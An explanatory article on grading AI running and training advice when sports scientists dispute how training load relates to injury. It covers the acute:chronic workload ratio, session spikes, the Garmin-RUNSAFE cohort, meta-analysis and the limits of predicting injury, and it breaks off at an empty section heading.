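# Evaluating AI Advice When the Underlying Science Is Disputed: The Case of Training Load and Injury

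## What it means to grade advice without an agreed answer

AI training advice is software-generated guidance on how far, how hard and how often to exercise, based on a person's goals or recorded workouts. Much of the advice for runners concerns how quickly to add distance, because many runners and coaches believe that adding it too fast causes injury. Sports scientists disagree about how training load (the amount of training a person does) relates to injury, and about whether the usual rules of thumb protect anyone. Anyone evaluating the advice therefore has no agreed answer to check it against. Runners care about staying uninjured, but that result takes a long time to show and depends on many things besides the advice.

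### Where the advice comes from

Some AI training advice comes from general chatbots. *To reach their fitness goals, they hired 'CoachGPT'* (Oman Observer, 2026), reprinted from the New York Times, describes a runner who uploaded more than a decade of running data to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and asked for a half-marathon plan. The reply included a warning that the runner's mileage had dropped so far that serious training too soon risked injury, and a custom plan followed within minutes. Subscribers to Strava, an app for logging workouts, can now give Claude read-only access to their training history instead of uploading it (Gadget, *Strava gets an AI running coach*, 2026). Watch makers have also begun to sell chat coaches. *Suunto AI Coach is free for three months, then paid* (tfk the5krunner, 2026) describes one that builds workouts and training plans from the owner's data.

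Running apps are a less clear case. Runna, a plan app that Strava owns, told the technology site TechRadar that its plans "are not created by AI": coaches design them, and an algorithm then adapts them to each runner's progress and feedback, as TechRadar's *Are AI training apps like Runna putting you at risk of injury?* records. For an evaluator the label matters little. The runner follows the adapted plan, and software did the adapting. (Some users blame Runna for their injuries, complaints that the5krunner's *Runna* (2026) calls real but unproven.)

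Google's health app compares a watch wearer's heart-rate-based load over the last seven days with the last four weeks and displays a status such as "Improving fitness" or "Over training". For paying users who opt in, an AI coach sets the weekly target. Google's help page *What are cardio load and target load?* says that staying within the target range can reduce the risk of injuries and burnout. Garmin watches show a similar ratio of recent to longer-term load.

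There are few good counts of how many people act on such advice, but the possible audience is large. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* and found that about half use chatbots and about four in ten own a smartwatch. A chart from the same survey, Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, puts the share who ask chatbots for diet and fitness information at 20 percent. That figure includes requests for recipes as well as running plans, so the share asking about training must be somewhat lower. Carveth (2026) reports in *Strava Year in Sport 2026 Report Findings for Runners* that Strava had more than 250 million users by December 2026, up from more than 180 million a year earlier. Many of them presumably just log their workouts.

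### Training load and the acute:chronic ratio

Coaches measure training load in two ways. External load is the work done, such as distance or speed. Internal load is the body's response to that work, and a common measure multiplies perceived effort by minutes, so an hour's run that feels like 5 out of 10 counts as 300 units. The two don't always rise together. A hot week of hard 10 km runs may produce more internal load than a cool week with more distance, and Google's watches, which use heart rate, could register a rise in load where a distance log shows none.

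Acute load is the load over the latest week. Chronic load is the average weekly load over roughly the latest three to six weeks, most often four. The acute:chronic workload ratio (ACWR) is acute load divided by chronic load. A runner who trains the same amount every week has a ratio of 1, and a sudden increase in training raises the ratio.

There is a complication in the denominator. Write $W_0$ for the latest week's load and $W_1, W_2, W_3$ for the three weeks before it. Ren, Boisbluche and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing pre-season workload variation in professional rugby union players*, set out the two usual forms. The coupled ratio counts the latest week in the chronic average as well:

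$$\text{coupled ACWR} = \frac{W_0}{\tfrac{1}{4}(W_0 + W_1 + W_2 + W_3)}$$

The uncoupled ratio leaves it out:

$$\text{uncoupled ACWR} = \frac{W_0}{\tfrac{1}{3}(W_1 + W_2 + W_3)}$$

In the coupled form a big week raises the top and the bottom of the fraction together, which damps the result. Even a runner who did almost nothing for three weeks and then ran 100 km could not exceed 4. The uncoupled ratio has no upper limit. If $u$ is the uncoupled ratio and $c$ the coupled one, a little algebra gives

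$$c = \frac{4u}{u+3}$$

so the two agree when the load is steady ($u = 1$) and drift apart as the latest week grows.

The choice between the two forms matters little when load changes only slightly, but it can matter when load jumps. Ren and colleagues compared both forms, along with a third that gives recent days more weight, in 57 professional rugby players. They found only small differences and concluded that the methods work equally well. But the squad's average ratios lay between about 0.8 and 1.2, where the formula above predicts near-agreement. In *Wearable Devices and Digital Biomarkers for Optimizing Training Tolerances and Athlete Performance*, a case study of a college soccer team, one group of players had a week with an uncoupled ratio of 1.68 and a coupled ratio of 1.43. Practitioners often treat 1.5 as the start of a "danger zone", and only the uncoupled ratio puts that week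 inside it.

### One plan and four verdicts

Suppose a runner has covered 30 km in each of the past three weeks, with a longest run of 12 km. An app now plans a week of 42 km that includes a 15 km run. Is the plan too ambitious?

One traditional answer is the 10 percent rule, under which weekly distance should not rise by more than a tenth. Another comes from the ACWR. *Relation Between Training Load and Recovery-Stress State in High-Performance Swimming* gives the usual labels, a "sweet spot" from 0.8 to 1.3 and a danger zone from 1.5 upwards, and a cautious evaluator might take 1.3 as the ceiling. A newer approach uses the session spike, the percentage by which one run exceeds the longest run of the previous 30 days. Here the evaluator allows up to 10 percent.

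| Rule | This plan | Limit | Verdict | What the rule would allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent rule | 40% rise | 10% | Too much | A week of up to 33 km |
| Coupled ACWR | 42 ÷ 33 = 1.27 | 1.3 | Acceptable | A week of up to 43.3 km |
| Uncoupled ACWR | 42 ÷ 30 = 1.40 | 1.3 | Too much | A week of up to 39 km |
| Session spike | 25% | 10% | Too much | Any weekly total, if no run exceeds 13.2 km |

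The two ACWR rows use the same training history and ceiling but give different results because one uses the coupled formula and the other uses the uncoupled formula, a distinction most runners will never have heard of. For this runner, any week between 39 and 43.3 km passes only under the coupled formula.

Both the formula and the ceiling are unsettled. Wareable's *How to use Garmin's Chronic Load and Load Ratio to avoid overtraining* reports Garmin's claim that injury risk begins at a ratio of around 1.5, and the 42 km week is under that limit by both formulas. Aarhus University's *Everything we thought about running injury development was wrong, study shows*, which argues against the ratio, describes the watches' limit as a 20 percent increase. That is a ratio of 1.2, and the week is over that limit by both formulas.

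Unlike the other rules, the session rule ignores the weekly total. Splitting the 42 km into four runs of 10.5 km removes the session spike, but the week still breaks the 10 percent rule. Cutting the week to 33 km while keeping the 15 km run satisfies the 10 percent rule but breaks the session rule. An app could satisfy either rule and break the other, and its developers could truthfully report that it follows a published guideline. Sports scientists have to settle which of the rules has evidence behind it, though the 25 percent spike falls in the 10 to 30 percent range that Aarhus University links to a 64 percent higher injury risk.

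### What the grader compares the advice with

Any evaluation needs a reference standard, which is whatever it treats as the correct answer, whether or not that answer is true. A disputed rule can easily become that standard. *loadbrief 50k*, a synthetic dataset on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, pairs made-up athletes with written risk assessments in which a ratio of 0.742 means "undertraining" and a ratio of 1.525 means the danger zone. A model graded against those assessments would score well by repeating the cut-offs. Its score would measure how closely it followed the rule, and would be just as high if the rule were worthless.

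A person can also serve as the reference standard. For BikeRadar's *I asked ChatGPT to be my new coach*, a journalist had ChatGPT write a 16-week plan for a marathon in under four hours and showed it to a running coach, Faye Johnson. Johnson called it generic and repetitive and pointed out that it had no hill sessions, but conceded that it would probably achieve the goal. Whether the plan passed depends on whether the test was about good coaching practice or about finishing in under four hours. Evaluators usually try to settle such questions with a rubric, a written list of criteria for marking an answer. A rubric makes the marking more orderly, but graders can still disagree about how to apply a single criterion. If the criterion were "Warns the runner if the ratio exceeds 1.3", two careful graders could mark the 42 km plan differently if nobody had told them which formula to use for the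 ratio.

An evaluator who prefers to count injuries needs to know the base rate, meaning how often injuries occur across the whole group. Aarhus University followed 5,205 runners for 18 months, and 35 percent of them sustained a running-related injury. A watch that predicted an injury for every runner on the first day would have been right about a third of the time without using any information about them. The rate per run is far lower, since the group recorded 588,071 runs, or roughly one injured runner for every 320 runs.

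### Disputed, delayed and noisy

The 42 km plan is hard to grade for three reasons: the correct answer is disputed, the outcome is delayed, and the outcome is noisy, meaning it also depends on chance and causes other than the advice. People tend to conflate these reasons, though each can occur without the other two.

Experts disagree about whether the chronic average should include the latest week, and that disagreement is the only obstacle to grading the app's choice. Both ratios can be calculated as soon as the app produces the plan, and neither depends on luck. For a forecast of the next return of Halley's Comet, due in 2061, the only obstacle is the wait, because astronomers agree on how to calculate the date and observation will settle the matter. In blackjack, the only obstacle is noise. The best play for a given hand can be calculated and the result arrives within a minute or so, but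 a player who chooses correctly still loses many hands.

These three problems call for different remedies. Waiting resolves delay, and a larger sample reduces noise, just as enough hands of blackjack will separate a good player from a lucky one. Neither would settle whether "chronic load" should include the current week. A factual dispute is more tractable. If researchers could observe enough runners for long enough, they could find out whether a 25 percent session spike raises the risk of injury, and by how much. They probably still disagree partly because of the delay and the noise. Training advice has all three problems, which make each other worse, and a grading method that avoids one may be undermined by another.

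### Four claims an evaluator might test

"Is this good advice?" is too vague to test. An evaluator could mean at least four things by it.

The most modest claim a grader can make is that the advice contains no gross errors. Checking this doesn't require a theory of injury. One runner interviewed for the Oman Observer's article found that the weekly distances in ChatGPT's marathon plan did not add up. Another, a coach with a marathon best of 2 hours 17 minutes, received workouts he "could not touch" because the chatbot had put too much weight on that one time. Nobody in the dispute over training load would defend either mistake. The 42 km plan contains no mistakes of this kind, so it would pass a test for gross error.

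A stronger claim is that the advice matches current knowledge. To test that, an evaluator has to say what current knowledge is, and the sources conflict. *Data-Driven External-Load Analytics*, a study of elite handball, treats an uncoupled ratio of 1.30 or more as a "clinically meaningful risk flag". Rasmus Nielsen, who led the Aarhus study, says the ratio "cannot predict injury risk at all". Advice that agrees with one contradicts the other. An evaluator can probably ask only that the advice reflect the dispute fairly, not that it match a rule.

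The claim that the advice reduces injury means that runners who follow it get hurt less often than they would have with other advice or none. One runner who completes the 42 km week unharmed is hardly evidence for this, since most weeks end without an injury anyway. Google's statement about injuries and burnout is a claim of this type. *Train Smarter, Not Harder*, by two Google authors, Speed and Harle (2024), also makes such a claim when it describes the ACWR as a means to "prevent injuries".

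Last, an evaluator might test whether the advice acknowledges uncertainty. For the 42 km plan, the app would need to tell the runner that common rules give conflicting answers about such a week and that the evidence behind them is disputed. A general disclaimer is not enough. Google's help page sensibly says that the target load "isn't a rigid rule, but a helpful guide", but a reader would not learn from this that researchers dispute the ratio that helps to set the target.

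If one of these claims is true of a piece of advice, the others may still be false. People can get hurt following a plan whose arithmetic is correct, and an AI can be frank about the evidence but still recommend a foolish schedule. A plan could even break every published rule and be safe, if the rules are wrong.

There are three main views on how to grade the advice. The first is that qualified experts should judge it, since they can weigh a plan as a whole even where the research is unsettled. The second is that the grade should depend on what happens to the people who follow the advice, above all whether they get injured. The third is that the grade should depend on how well the advice reports the evidence, including how much doubt remains.

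## The dispute over training load and injury

The acute:chronic ratio began in professional team sport, and most of the evidence about it still comes from there. Sports scientists Billy Hulin and Tim Gabbett first linked it to injuries in cricket. With colleagues, they counted the balls that 28 elite fast bowlers bowled each week. When a bowler exceeded twice their four-week average, their risk of injury the following week was about three times as high as after a week at or somewhat below the average.

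The reasoning draws on a 1975 model by Banister and colleagues, in which athletic performance depends on fitness minus fatigue. Hulin and Gabbett used chronic load to represent fitness and acute load to represent fatigue. On this view, an athlete whose acute load far exceeds their chronic load is doing work that the past month's training hasn't prepared them for.

### From cricket to a general rule

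The next study was in rugby league. In *The acute:chronic workload ratio predicts injury*, Hulin, Gabbett and colleagues (2015) tracked 53 players at one elite club by satellite positioning over two seasons. They recorded 205 injuries that made a player miss match time or fail to complete training. The table gives the share of player-weeks with an injury in each band of the ratio.

| Ratio | Injured in the same week | Injured in the following week |
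|---|---|---|
| 0.30 or less | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| 0.31–0.66 | 5.0% | 8.9% |
| 0.67–1.02 | 10.2% | 7.8% |
| 1.03–1.38 | 7.2% | 7.8% |
| 1.39–1.74 | 10.9% | 10.5% |
| 1.75–2.10 | 8.3% | 8.1% |
| 2.11 or more | 16.7% | 11.8% |

Hulin and colleagues concluded that the ratio predicts injury better than acute or chronic load does alone. The top band stands out, but it contains very few player-weeks. The 16.7 percent has a margin of error of 14.4 points either way, which fits three injuries in 18 player-weeks, and the 11.8 percent fits two injuries in 17. Below 2.11, injury risk is hardly related to the ratio. Players between 1.75 and 2.10, well inside what later became the danger zone, were injured slightly less often in the same week than players between 0.67 and 1.02.

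More surprisingly, a high chronic load seemed to protect players as long as their training stayed steady. When their two-week ratio was moderate, players who averaged more than about 16 km a week had an injury risk of 6.2 percent, compared with 9.3 percent for those who averaged less. But when the heavy trainers' two-week ratio reached 1.54, their risk was 28.6 percent, the highest in the study.

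In 2016, Gabbett developed this into a general argument that hard training builds the fitness that protects athletes, and that injuries come from rapid increases in training rather than the amount. He used data from cricket, Australian football and rugby league to identify a "sweet spot" (0.8 to 1.3) and a danger zone (1.5 or more). In the same year, an International Olympic Committee consensus suggested using the ratio. Gabbett also urged caution in applying the figures to individual sports until more data were available. The version that runners now see on their watches seems to omit that warning.

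The idea that load matters only relative to preparation could explain why studies disagree. *Training Load and Fatigue Marker Associations with Injury and Illness*, a systematic review, found that a rise in weekly load was associated with more injuries among elite rugby union players but fewer among elite cricketers.

Proponents can also explain athletes who don't fit the theory. *A new conceptual framework for managing hamstring injury risk in soccer*, a review that still repeats Gabbett's advice, describes aerobic fitness, speed and strength as "moderators" that raise or lower the risk at a given load. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute. Unless researchers measured fitness and stated their predictions beforehand, someone can attribute an injury at a ratio of 1.1 to poor fitness and a healthy season at 1.8 to good fitness.

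Hulin and Gabbett later wrote that they regretted using the word "predict" in the titles of their papers. They also wrote that practitioners should never look at the ratio in isolation, and that training does not have to stop when the ratio reaches 1.5.

### What dividing does to the numbers

Much of the critics' case concerns the denominator. In the coupled ratio the latest week counts in both halves, so acute and chronic load correlate even if one week's training has nothing to do with the next. Suppose the four weekly loads are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$. Write $C$ for their average. Then

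$$\operatorname{corr}(W_0, C) = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(W_0, C)}{\operatorname{sd}(W_0)\,\operatorname{sd}(C)} = \frac{\sigma^2/4}{\sigma \cdot \sigma/2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

In the coupled form, the arithmetic alone produces a correlation of 0.5 between acute and chronic load, whereas the same calculation gives zero in the uncoupled form. Dividing by chronic load is a sensible adjustment only if acute load really tends to rise in proportion to it, and coupling makes that tendency appear stronger than it is.

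This built-in correlation is less damaging than it sounds, because both forms of the ratio rank any set of weeks in the same order. The formula $c = 4u/(u+3)$ means that the coupled ratio rises whenever the uncoupled one does. A coupled 1.3 is an uncoupled ratio of about 1.44, and a coupled 1.5 is an uncoupled 1.8. An evaluator who converts the cut-offs gets the same verdict from either form. Coupling can't by itself make injured athletes look different from uninjured ones, though it can mislead people about where a threshold lies.

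A more serious objection is to dividing acute load by chronic load at all. Impellizzeri, Woodcock and colleagues (2020), in *What Role Do Chronic Workloads Play in the Acute to Chronic Workload Ratio?*, reanalysed three seasons of data from a team in Serie A, Italy's top football league, covering 34 players, 1,919 player-weeks and 70 non-contact injuries. The actual ratio gave an odds ratio of 2.45, meaning that the odds of injury (the chance of an injury divided by the chance of none) were 2.45 times as high for each rise of 1 in the ratio. The researchers then divided everyone's acute load by the same number instead of by each player's chronic load.

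| Acute load divided by | Odds ratio per unit | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The player's own chronic load | 2.45 | 1.28–4.71 |
| 500 | 1.25 | 1.03–1.52 |
| 1,000 | 1.56 | 1.05–2.30 |
| 1,510 (the average chronic load) | 1.95 | 1.08–3.52 |
| 2,000 | 2.42 | 1.10–5.30 |
| 2,500 | 3.02 | 1.13–8.03 |

A constant can't contain any information about a player's preparation, yet dividing by 2,000 nearly reproduces the original result. To see why, take a model in which the logarithm of the odds rises in a straight line with acute load $A$, and divide $A$ by a constant $k$:

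$$\ln(\text{odds}) = \alpha + \beta A = \alpha + (\beta k)\,\frac{A}{k}$$

The model's estimate for each player stays the same. Only the unit has changed, as when someone quotes a risk per kilometre instead of per metre. The odds ratio per unit is now $e^{\beta k}$, so anyone can get a bigger odds ratio by picking a bigger $k$.

Real chronic loads vary, so Impellizzeri and colleagues also divided acute load by random numbers with the same mean and spread as the real chronic loads. This is like giving each player the training history of a random teammate. Over 25 attempts, the odds ratios ranged from 1.16 to 2.07. When they halved the spread of the random numbers, the odds ratios reached as high as 2.70. They concluded that chronic load adds nothing and that the field should drop both the ratio and the theory behind it.

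The case against the ratio is convincing. The case against the theory seems to go further than the data allow. The genuine odds ratio of 2.45 was higher than all 25 that came from random numbers with the same spread. A fairer comparison puts each measure on the scale of its own typical variation (one standard deviation). On that scale the odds ratio is about 1.27 for the genuine ratio and 1.22 for acute load alone. The gap is small, and 70 injuries are too few to tell whether it is real. (Neither measure separated injured from uninjured weeks much better than a coin toss, which is a further problem for anyone who wants to predict individual injuries.)

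Impellizzeri and colleagues also split the player-weeks at the median chronic load. In the lower half, the odds ratio was 3.58 with the real ratio and 2.90 with the constant 1,510. In the upper half, neither odds ratio differed clearly from 1. They take this to show that the protective effect of chronic load is an artefact, since a constant reproduces it. But they used the players' real chronic loads to make the split, so the result shows only that dividing by chronic load is unnecessary, not that past training is irrelevant. They also tested directly whether acute load matters more when chronic load is low and found no such effect, though again with only 70 injuries.

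In *A new statistical approach to training load and injury risk*, Bache-Mathiesen, Andersen and colleagues (2023) analysed 1,977 injuries among 1,465 players over eight seasons of Qatar's top football league. They entered acute and chronic load as separate variables, rather than as a ratio, and found that the effect of one depended on the level of the other. Players with little or no recent training had the highest risk, and players with a medium amount had the lowest. So Gabbett's central idea, that the effect of a load depends on preparation, may hold even if his formula does not. The study supports this only loosely, because "acute load" in its main model covered a single day and reverse causation affects that day's figures.

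Researchers must also choose how to calculate the ratio. Ding, Weldon and colleagues (2026), in *Acute:chronic workload ratio and load management for team sports*, reviewed 41 studies and found chronic windows of two, three and four weeks, simple averages and averages that weight recent days more heavily, coupled and uncoupled forms, and both internal and external load. These options combine into 24 versions, before anyone picks a cut-off. If a researcher ran 24 independent tests on data with no real effect, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5 percent level would be 71 percent. The versions overlap, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5 percent. Cut-offs also vary. Hulin and colleagues set theirs by distance from the average in their own data, so a "very high" ratio starts at 2.11 in one of their analyses and 1.54 in another.

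### The sore athlete who trains less

Suppose a runner who does 40 km a week develops a sore Achilles tendon. They cut back to 20 km for two weeks, feel better, and return to 40 km, and the tendon gives out. The uncoupled ratio for the final week is 40 divided by the average of 40, 20 and 20, or 1.5. The data now contain an injury in the danger zone, although the trouble began when the ratio was 1. If the runner had reported the injury in the first week at 20 km, it would have been recorded at a ratio of 0.5.

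This is reverse causation, in which the injury changes the training before anyone records the injury. As the example shows, it can push the results either way. Ding and colleagues treat it as a central obstacle to any causal claim about the ratio. Some researchers have tried to avoid this problem by discarding data from the days just before an injury. The number of days varies, from three in one study to seven in others, and neither would help with a tendon that has been sore for three weeks.

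The Qatari data show how large the distortion can be. In a simple weekly model by Bache-Mathiesen and colleagues, players who had averaged 150 minutes of activity a day over the previous three weeks had about a 5 percent chance of injury if they did only 20 minutes in the current week, and about 1 percent if they did 300 minutes. The likelier explanation is that players who got hurt early in the week stopped training for the rest of it, not that players can avoid injury by training more. In the cricket study, heavier bowling also went with fewer injuries in the same week, and the researchers suspected the same cause.

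### The Garmin-RUNSAFE cohort

Unlike these studies, the Aarhus study, formally the Garmin-RUNSAFE Running Health Study, followed recreational runners. Recruitment ran from July to December 2019 and follow-up ended in January 2021, according to *Runners with a high body mass index and previous running-related problems*, a paper on the same cohort. Much of the running therefore took place during the pandemic, when organisers cancelled many races. Garmin recruited the participants, but Aarhus University says the company had no influence on the design or the analysis.

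In *How much running is too much*, Frandsen, Hulme and colleagues (2025) analysed the runs of 5,205 people with an average age of about 46. They measured increases in distance in three ways: the session spike, the uncoupled ACWR and the week-to-week change. The outcome was self-reported overuse injury. For session spikes, they found the following injury rates relative to runs no more than 10 percent longer than the runner's longest recent run.

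| Session spike | Rate ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10%, up to 30% | 1.64 | 1.31–2.05 |
| More than 30%, up to 100% | 1.52 | 1.16–2.00 |
| More than 100% | 2.28 | 1.50–3.48 |

The week-to-week change had no relationship with injury. For the ACWR the relationship ran backwards: the higher the ratio, the lower the injury rate.

The 15 km run in the 42 km plan falls in the first row. A rate ratio of 1.64 would raise the overall rate of one injured runner per 320 runs to very roughly one per 195. The increase is real if the effect is causal, though nearly all such runs would still end without an injury.

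In the table, a moderate spike carried a slightly lower injury rate than a small one, but the intervals overlap so much that the data can't separate them. There is also little reason to think that 10 percent is a natural boundary, since the researchers chose the bands. *How much running is too much*, a BMJ blog post by two members of the research team, suggests that the safe increase may be far below 10 percent. This appears to be based on a 19 percent higher injury rate for increases of 1 to 10 percent, which was not statistically significant, so a limit of 5 percent would be a guess.

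The same post calls the study a "paradigm-shift" and says the findings overturn two decades of research, including the team's own. But it calls the study a valuable tool for safer progression only if other studies confirm the findings. It also describes the ACWR result as "no clear association", which is milder than the inverse relationship in the paper. An inverse relationship is harder to explain, because hardly anyone believes that a sudden jump in weekly distance protects a runner from injury.

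*How Much Running Is Too Much*, a detailed reply on the blog Running with Rock, argues that big jumps in the ratio mostly happen after a holiday or a pre-race taper, when the runner is returning to a familiar distance. The blogger's recent weeks were 70, 60, 75, 55 and 42 miles, with 75 planned next, which gives a ratio of about 1.3 for a weekly distance this runner has managed many times. Runners who are slowly building up to unfamiliar distances have lower ratios and perhaps more injuries, which would explain the inverse result without any protective effect. Reverse causation would also explain it, since runners cut their distance when they feel a niggle and increase it when they feel well.

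Running with Rock also objects that the study ties each injury to the most recent run. A runner who goes unusually far on Sunday and first notices pain during a short run on Tuesday counts as injured on the short run. The objection is fair, but such errors would tend to hide an effect of session spikes, so they are a poor explanation for finding one. The lack of data on intensity is more worrying, because a run much longer than any in the past month will often be a race, and people run races hard. Some of the extra injuries may come from the pace rather than the distance.

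*Using Self-Reported Training Characteristics to Better Understand Who Is More Likely to Sustain Running-Related Injuries Than Others*, another analysis of the cohort, covers 7,391 runners, about 58 percent of whom were injured within 1,000 km. Runners who reported a biggest recent week of more than 105 km had an injury risk 31.6 percentage points lower than the comparison group. Gabbett's theory that heavy training protects against injury would predict this result, but so would the simpler theory that people who break down at high mileage stop running it.

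Outsiders can't try to separate these explanations with the original data, because the consent that participants gave doesn't allow Aarhus to share it.

### Pooling the team-sport studies

By 2021 the team-sport evidence was mixed. Zouhal, Boullosa and colleagues (2021), in *Acute: Chronic Workload Ratio: Is There Scientific Evidence?*, introduced seven articles on the question. One found no link between spikes in the ratio and later injury in 15 professional footballers. Another found a link in youth players. A third found an association between the ratio and injuries but no "sweet spot". A fourth noted that nobody had validated the ratio in individual sports. The editors concluded that monitoring with simple tools like the ratio "should not be abandoned".

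Ding and colleagues have since pooled the results that they could convert to a common scale, from 16 studies with 797 athletes. A high ratio went with more injuries, with an average effect of $g = 0.35$ (95 percent confidence interval 0.16 to 0.54). Hedges' $g$ measures a difference in standard deviations, so it doesn't mean a 35 percent increase in risk. The usual conversion turns it back into an odds ratio:

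$$\ln(\text{OR}) = \frac{\pi}{\sqrt{3}}\,g \approx 1.81 \times 0.35 \approx 0.63, \qquad \text{OR} \approx 1.9$$

Ding and colleagues warn that this does not imply a single change in injury probability, because base rates and the definition of a high ratio vary between the studies.

The results behind the average also vary widely. $I^2$, the share of the variation between results that goes beyond sampling error, was 95.8 percent. A rough calculation from the variances that Ding and colleagues report suggests that the true effect in a new setting could lie anywhere between $g = -0.5$ and $g = 1.2$, or an odds ratio between 0.4 and almost 9. In some settings, then, a high ratio could go with fewer injuries, as it did among the Garmin runners.

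The association was almost the same for two-, three- and four-week windows (0.35, 0.35 and 0.34), which helps the proponents because the choice of window may matter less than critics feared. Impellizzeri and colleagues argue that every version of the ratio has acute load in the numerator, so they all share the same artefact. A meta-analysis can't remove a flaw shared by all the odds ratios it pools.

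The breakdown by type of injury is harder to interpret, because the association was almost equally strong for non-contact injuries (0.55) and contact injuries (0.54). If the ratio measures how poorly prepared an athlete's muscles and tendons are, it should predict hamstring strains better than collision injuries. Exposure could explain the similarity, since a footballer who plays three games in eight days has a high acute load and also spends more time at risk of a collision. Fatigue could explain it too, if tired players react late and tackle badly. Counting contact injuries per minute of match play would help, because if players with high ratios still had more of them, exposure alone could not be the reason.

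For time-loss injuries, which keep a player out of training or matches, the association was close to zero (0.01, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.37). Ding and colleagues suggest that this category dilutes the effect by mixing injuries with different causes, but a mixture of contact and non-contact injuries should still show an effect of about 0.55 if each kind does. The difference more likely comes from which studies reported which outcome, or from chance, since the interval is wide enough to include the overall average. Still, a missed match is hard to overlook or exaggerate, so the near-zero association is awkward for the proponents.

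The meta-analysis can't settle the argument about runners because its criteria excluded individual sports and recreational athletes. Its search for studies also ended in October 2024, before the Garmin-RUNSAFE paper came out. A ratio could be mildly informative for professional footballers but useless for someone training for a first half marathon.

### Common ground and a deciding experiment

Hardly anyone in the dispute now defends using the ratio alone to predict injury. Hulin and Gabbett reject that use, Ding and colleagues would keep the ratio as a prompt to look more closely at an athlete, and Impellizzeri and colleagues would drop it altogether. Researchers also widely agree that injuries have many causes and that observational studies can't show whether lowering an athlete's ratio would prevent an injury.

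An evaluator can already mark down an app that tells a runner injuries begin at a ratio of 1.5, because both proponents and critics would reject that claim. Suggesting that the runner build up the long run gradually contradicts neither group, as long as the app doesn't present 10 percent as a proven limit.

Researchers still disagree about whether the acute-to-chronic workload ratio adds any information beyond acute load, whether past training protects people or just identifies those who are hard to injure, and whether to monitor weekly load or the load of each run. More cohort studies of the same kind are unlikely to resolve these disagreements, because people will keep changing their training when they are sore, which alters what researchers are trying to study.

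An experiment could avoid that problem by randomly assigning runners to a cap on session spikes, a cap on the weekly ratio, both caps or neither. If Frandsen and colleagues are right, the session cap should reduce injuries and the ratio cap should do little. If Gabbett's advice carries over to running, the ratio cap should help. Another group could have a flat limit on weekly distance, set so that the group runs as far on average as the group with the ratio cap. This would be the experimental version of dividing by a constant. If chronic load matters, the ratio cap should prevent more injuries than the flat limit.

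Such a trial would need to record pace and count injuries per kilometre as well as per run, because a longer run gives a person more chances to get hurt. Researchers have already run a trial of load management using the ratio in young footballers, but that is weak evidence about a runner's long run. A cheaper first step would be to repeat the session-spike analysis on another large set of running logs, fixing the bands in advance and comparing each week's injuries with that week's longest run, as Running with Rock proposes. This wouldn't establish cause, but if the association didn't reappear, there would be little reason to include the session rule in a training plan.

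## Why injury is hard to predict for one athlete

An app couldn't use a warning sign to tell which runners will get hurt, even if the sign meant that a runner's risk had doubled. If 2 percent of weeks without the sign end in injury, then 4 percent of weeks with it do, so 96 of every 100 flagged weeks pass without injury.

Most injuries would also occur in weeks without the sign. If the sign appears in one week out of ten, then over 1,000 weeks, the 100 weeks with the sign would include 4 injuries and the 900 without it would include 18. A runner who rested in every week with the sign would avoid at most 4 of the 22 injuries. For more than half of the weeks with the sign to include an injury, the sign would have to multiply the 2 percent risk by more than 25.

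A risk factor is anything associated with more frequent injury in a group, while a prediction is about which people in the group will get hurt. A factor that doubles the risk matters a great deal to a company that advises a million runners, because removing the cause would prevent half the injuries in the weeks flagged as high-risk, but it is much less useful to one runner deciding whether to run on Sunday.

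Real warning signs perform much like the invented one. Carbone, Sampietro and colleagues (*Is the Relationship between Acute and Chronic Workload a Valid Predictive Injury*, 2022) estimated that Argentine footballers in the top quarter of the acute:chronic workload ratio had only a 7 percent chance of injury.

### Bahr's case against screening

Many teams test players' strength and movement before the season to find out who is likely to get injured. Bahr (2016), in *Why screening tests to predict injury do not work*, argues that such a test must pass three stages. First, researchers must show that scores are related to later injuries. Second, they must set a cut-off and check, in new athletes, how well it identifies those who get hurt. Third, a trial must show that giving preventive exercises only to high-risk athletes works better than giving them to everyone. Bahr found no test that predicted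 injury well enough to pass the second stage, and no trial that supported screening.

The main obstacle is overlap. In a study of 614 footballers, 190 of whom strained a hamstring, strength was related to injury, but the scores of injured and uninjured players covered almost the same range. Researchers usually measure this separation, called discrimination, by the area under the curve (AUC). If someone picks one injured and one uninjured athlete at random, the AUC is the chance that the test ranks the injured one as the greater risk. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, with averages $d$ standard deviations apart, then

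$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The hamstring test had an AUC of 0.56, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.2 standard deviations. An AUC of 0.9 would need a gap of 1.8.

A yes-or-no risk factor has no overlapping scores, but it still predicts poorly when injuries are rare. Bahr calls previous injury by far the strongest risk factor and gives an example from Icelandic football, in which researchers counted each leg separately. Of 74 legs with an earlier hamstring injury, 10 had a new one that season, compared with 9 of the other 442. The odds ratio was 7.4, the highest on record for this risk factor. Yet 86 percent of the previously injured legs had no new hamstring injury, and almost half of the new injuries were in legs without an earlier one.

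Bahr's remedy is to give the whole team the preventive exercise, which is cheap and safe. This works less well for training load. Telling every runner to cut their distance would make them miss training they want, and acting on a flag that is wrong 96 times out of 100 would do the same to fewer runners.

### The reply to Bahr

In *Do not throw the baby out with the bathwater*, Verhagen, van Dyk and colleagues agree that every athlete should get effective prevention, but they argue that screening can be useful even if it can't identify which athletes will get hurt. Among female football and handball players who had previously injured an anterior cruciate ligament (ACL), which stabilises the knee, only 29 percent had a new ACL injury, but their risk was 3.6 times that of other players. A good clinician would give these previously injured players tests and exercises beyond the team's programme,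 even though most of them would have avoided a new ACL injury without the extra care.

Verhagen and colleagues also think the usual studies make screening look worse than it is. Injuries come from several factors acting together, so any single test will look weak. Risk also changes during a season, whereas most studies measure it once. Athletes who do badly on a test often get treatment, which lowers their risk and makes the test appear wrong. The same would happen to an AI coach whose users followed its advice, because each warning that prevented an injury would look like a false alarm.

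Bahr and his critics are partly applying different standards. Predicting who will get hurt requires good discrimination, while estimating risk requires good calibration, meaning that stated probabilities match how often injuries happen. Of the athletes told their risk is 10 percent, about one in ten should get injured. A model could be well calibrated just by giving everyone the base rate, so Bahr's critics need models whose estimates differ between athletes and are still accurate.

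### How well the models do

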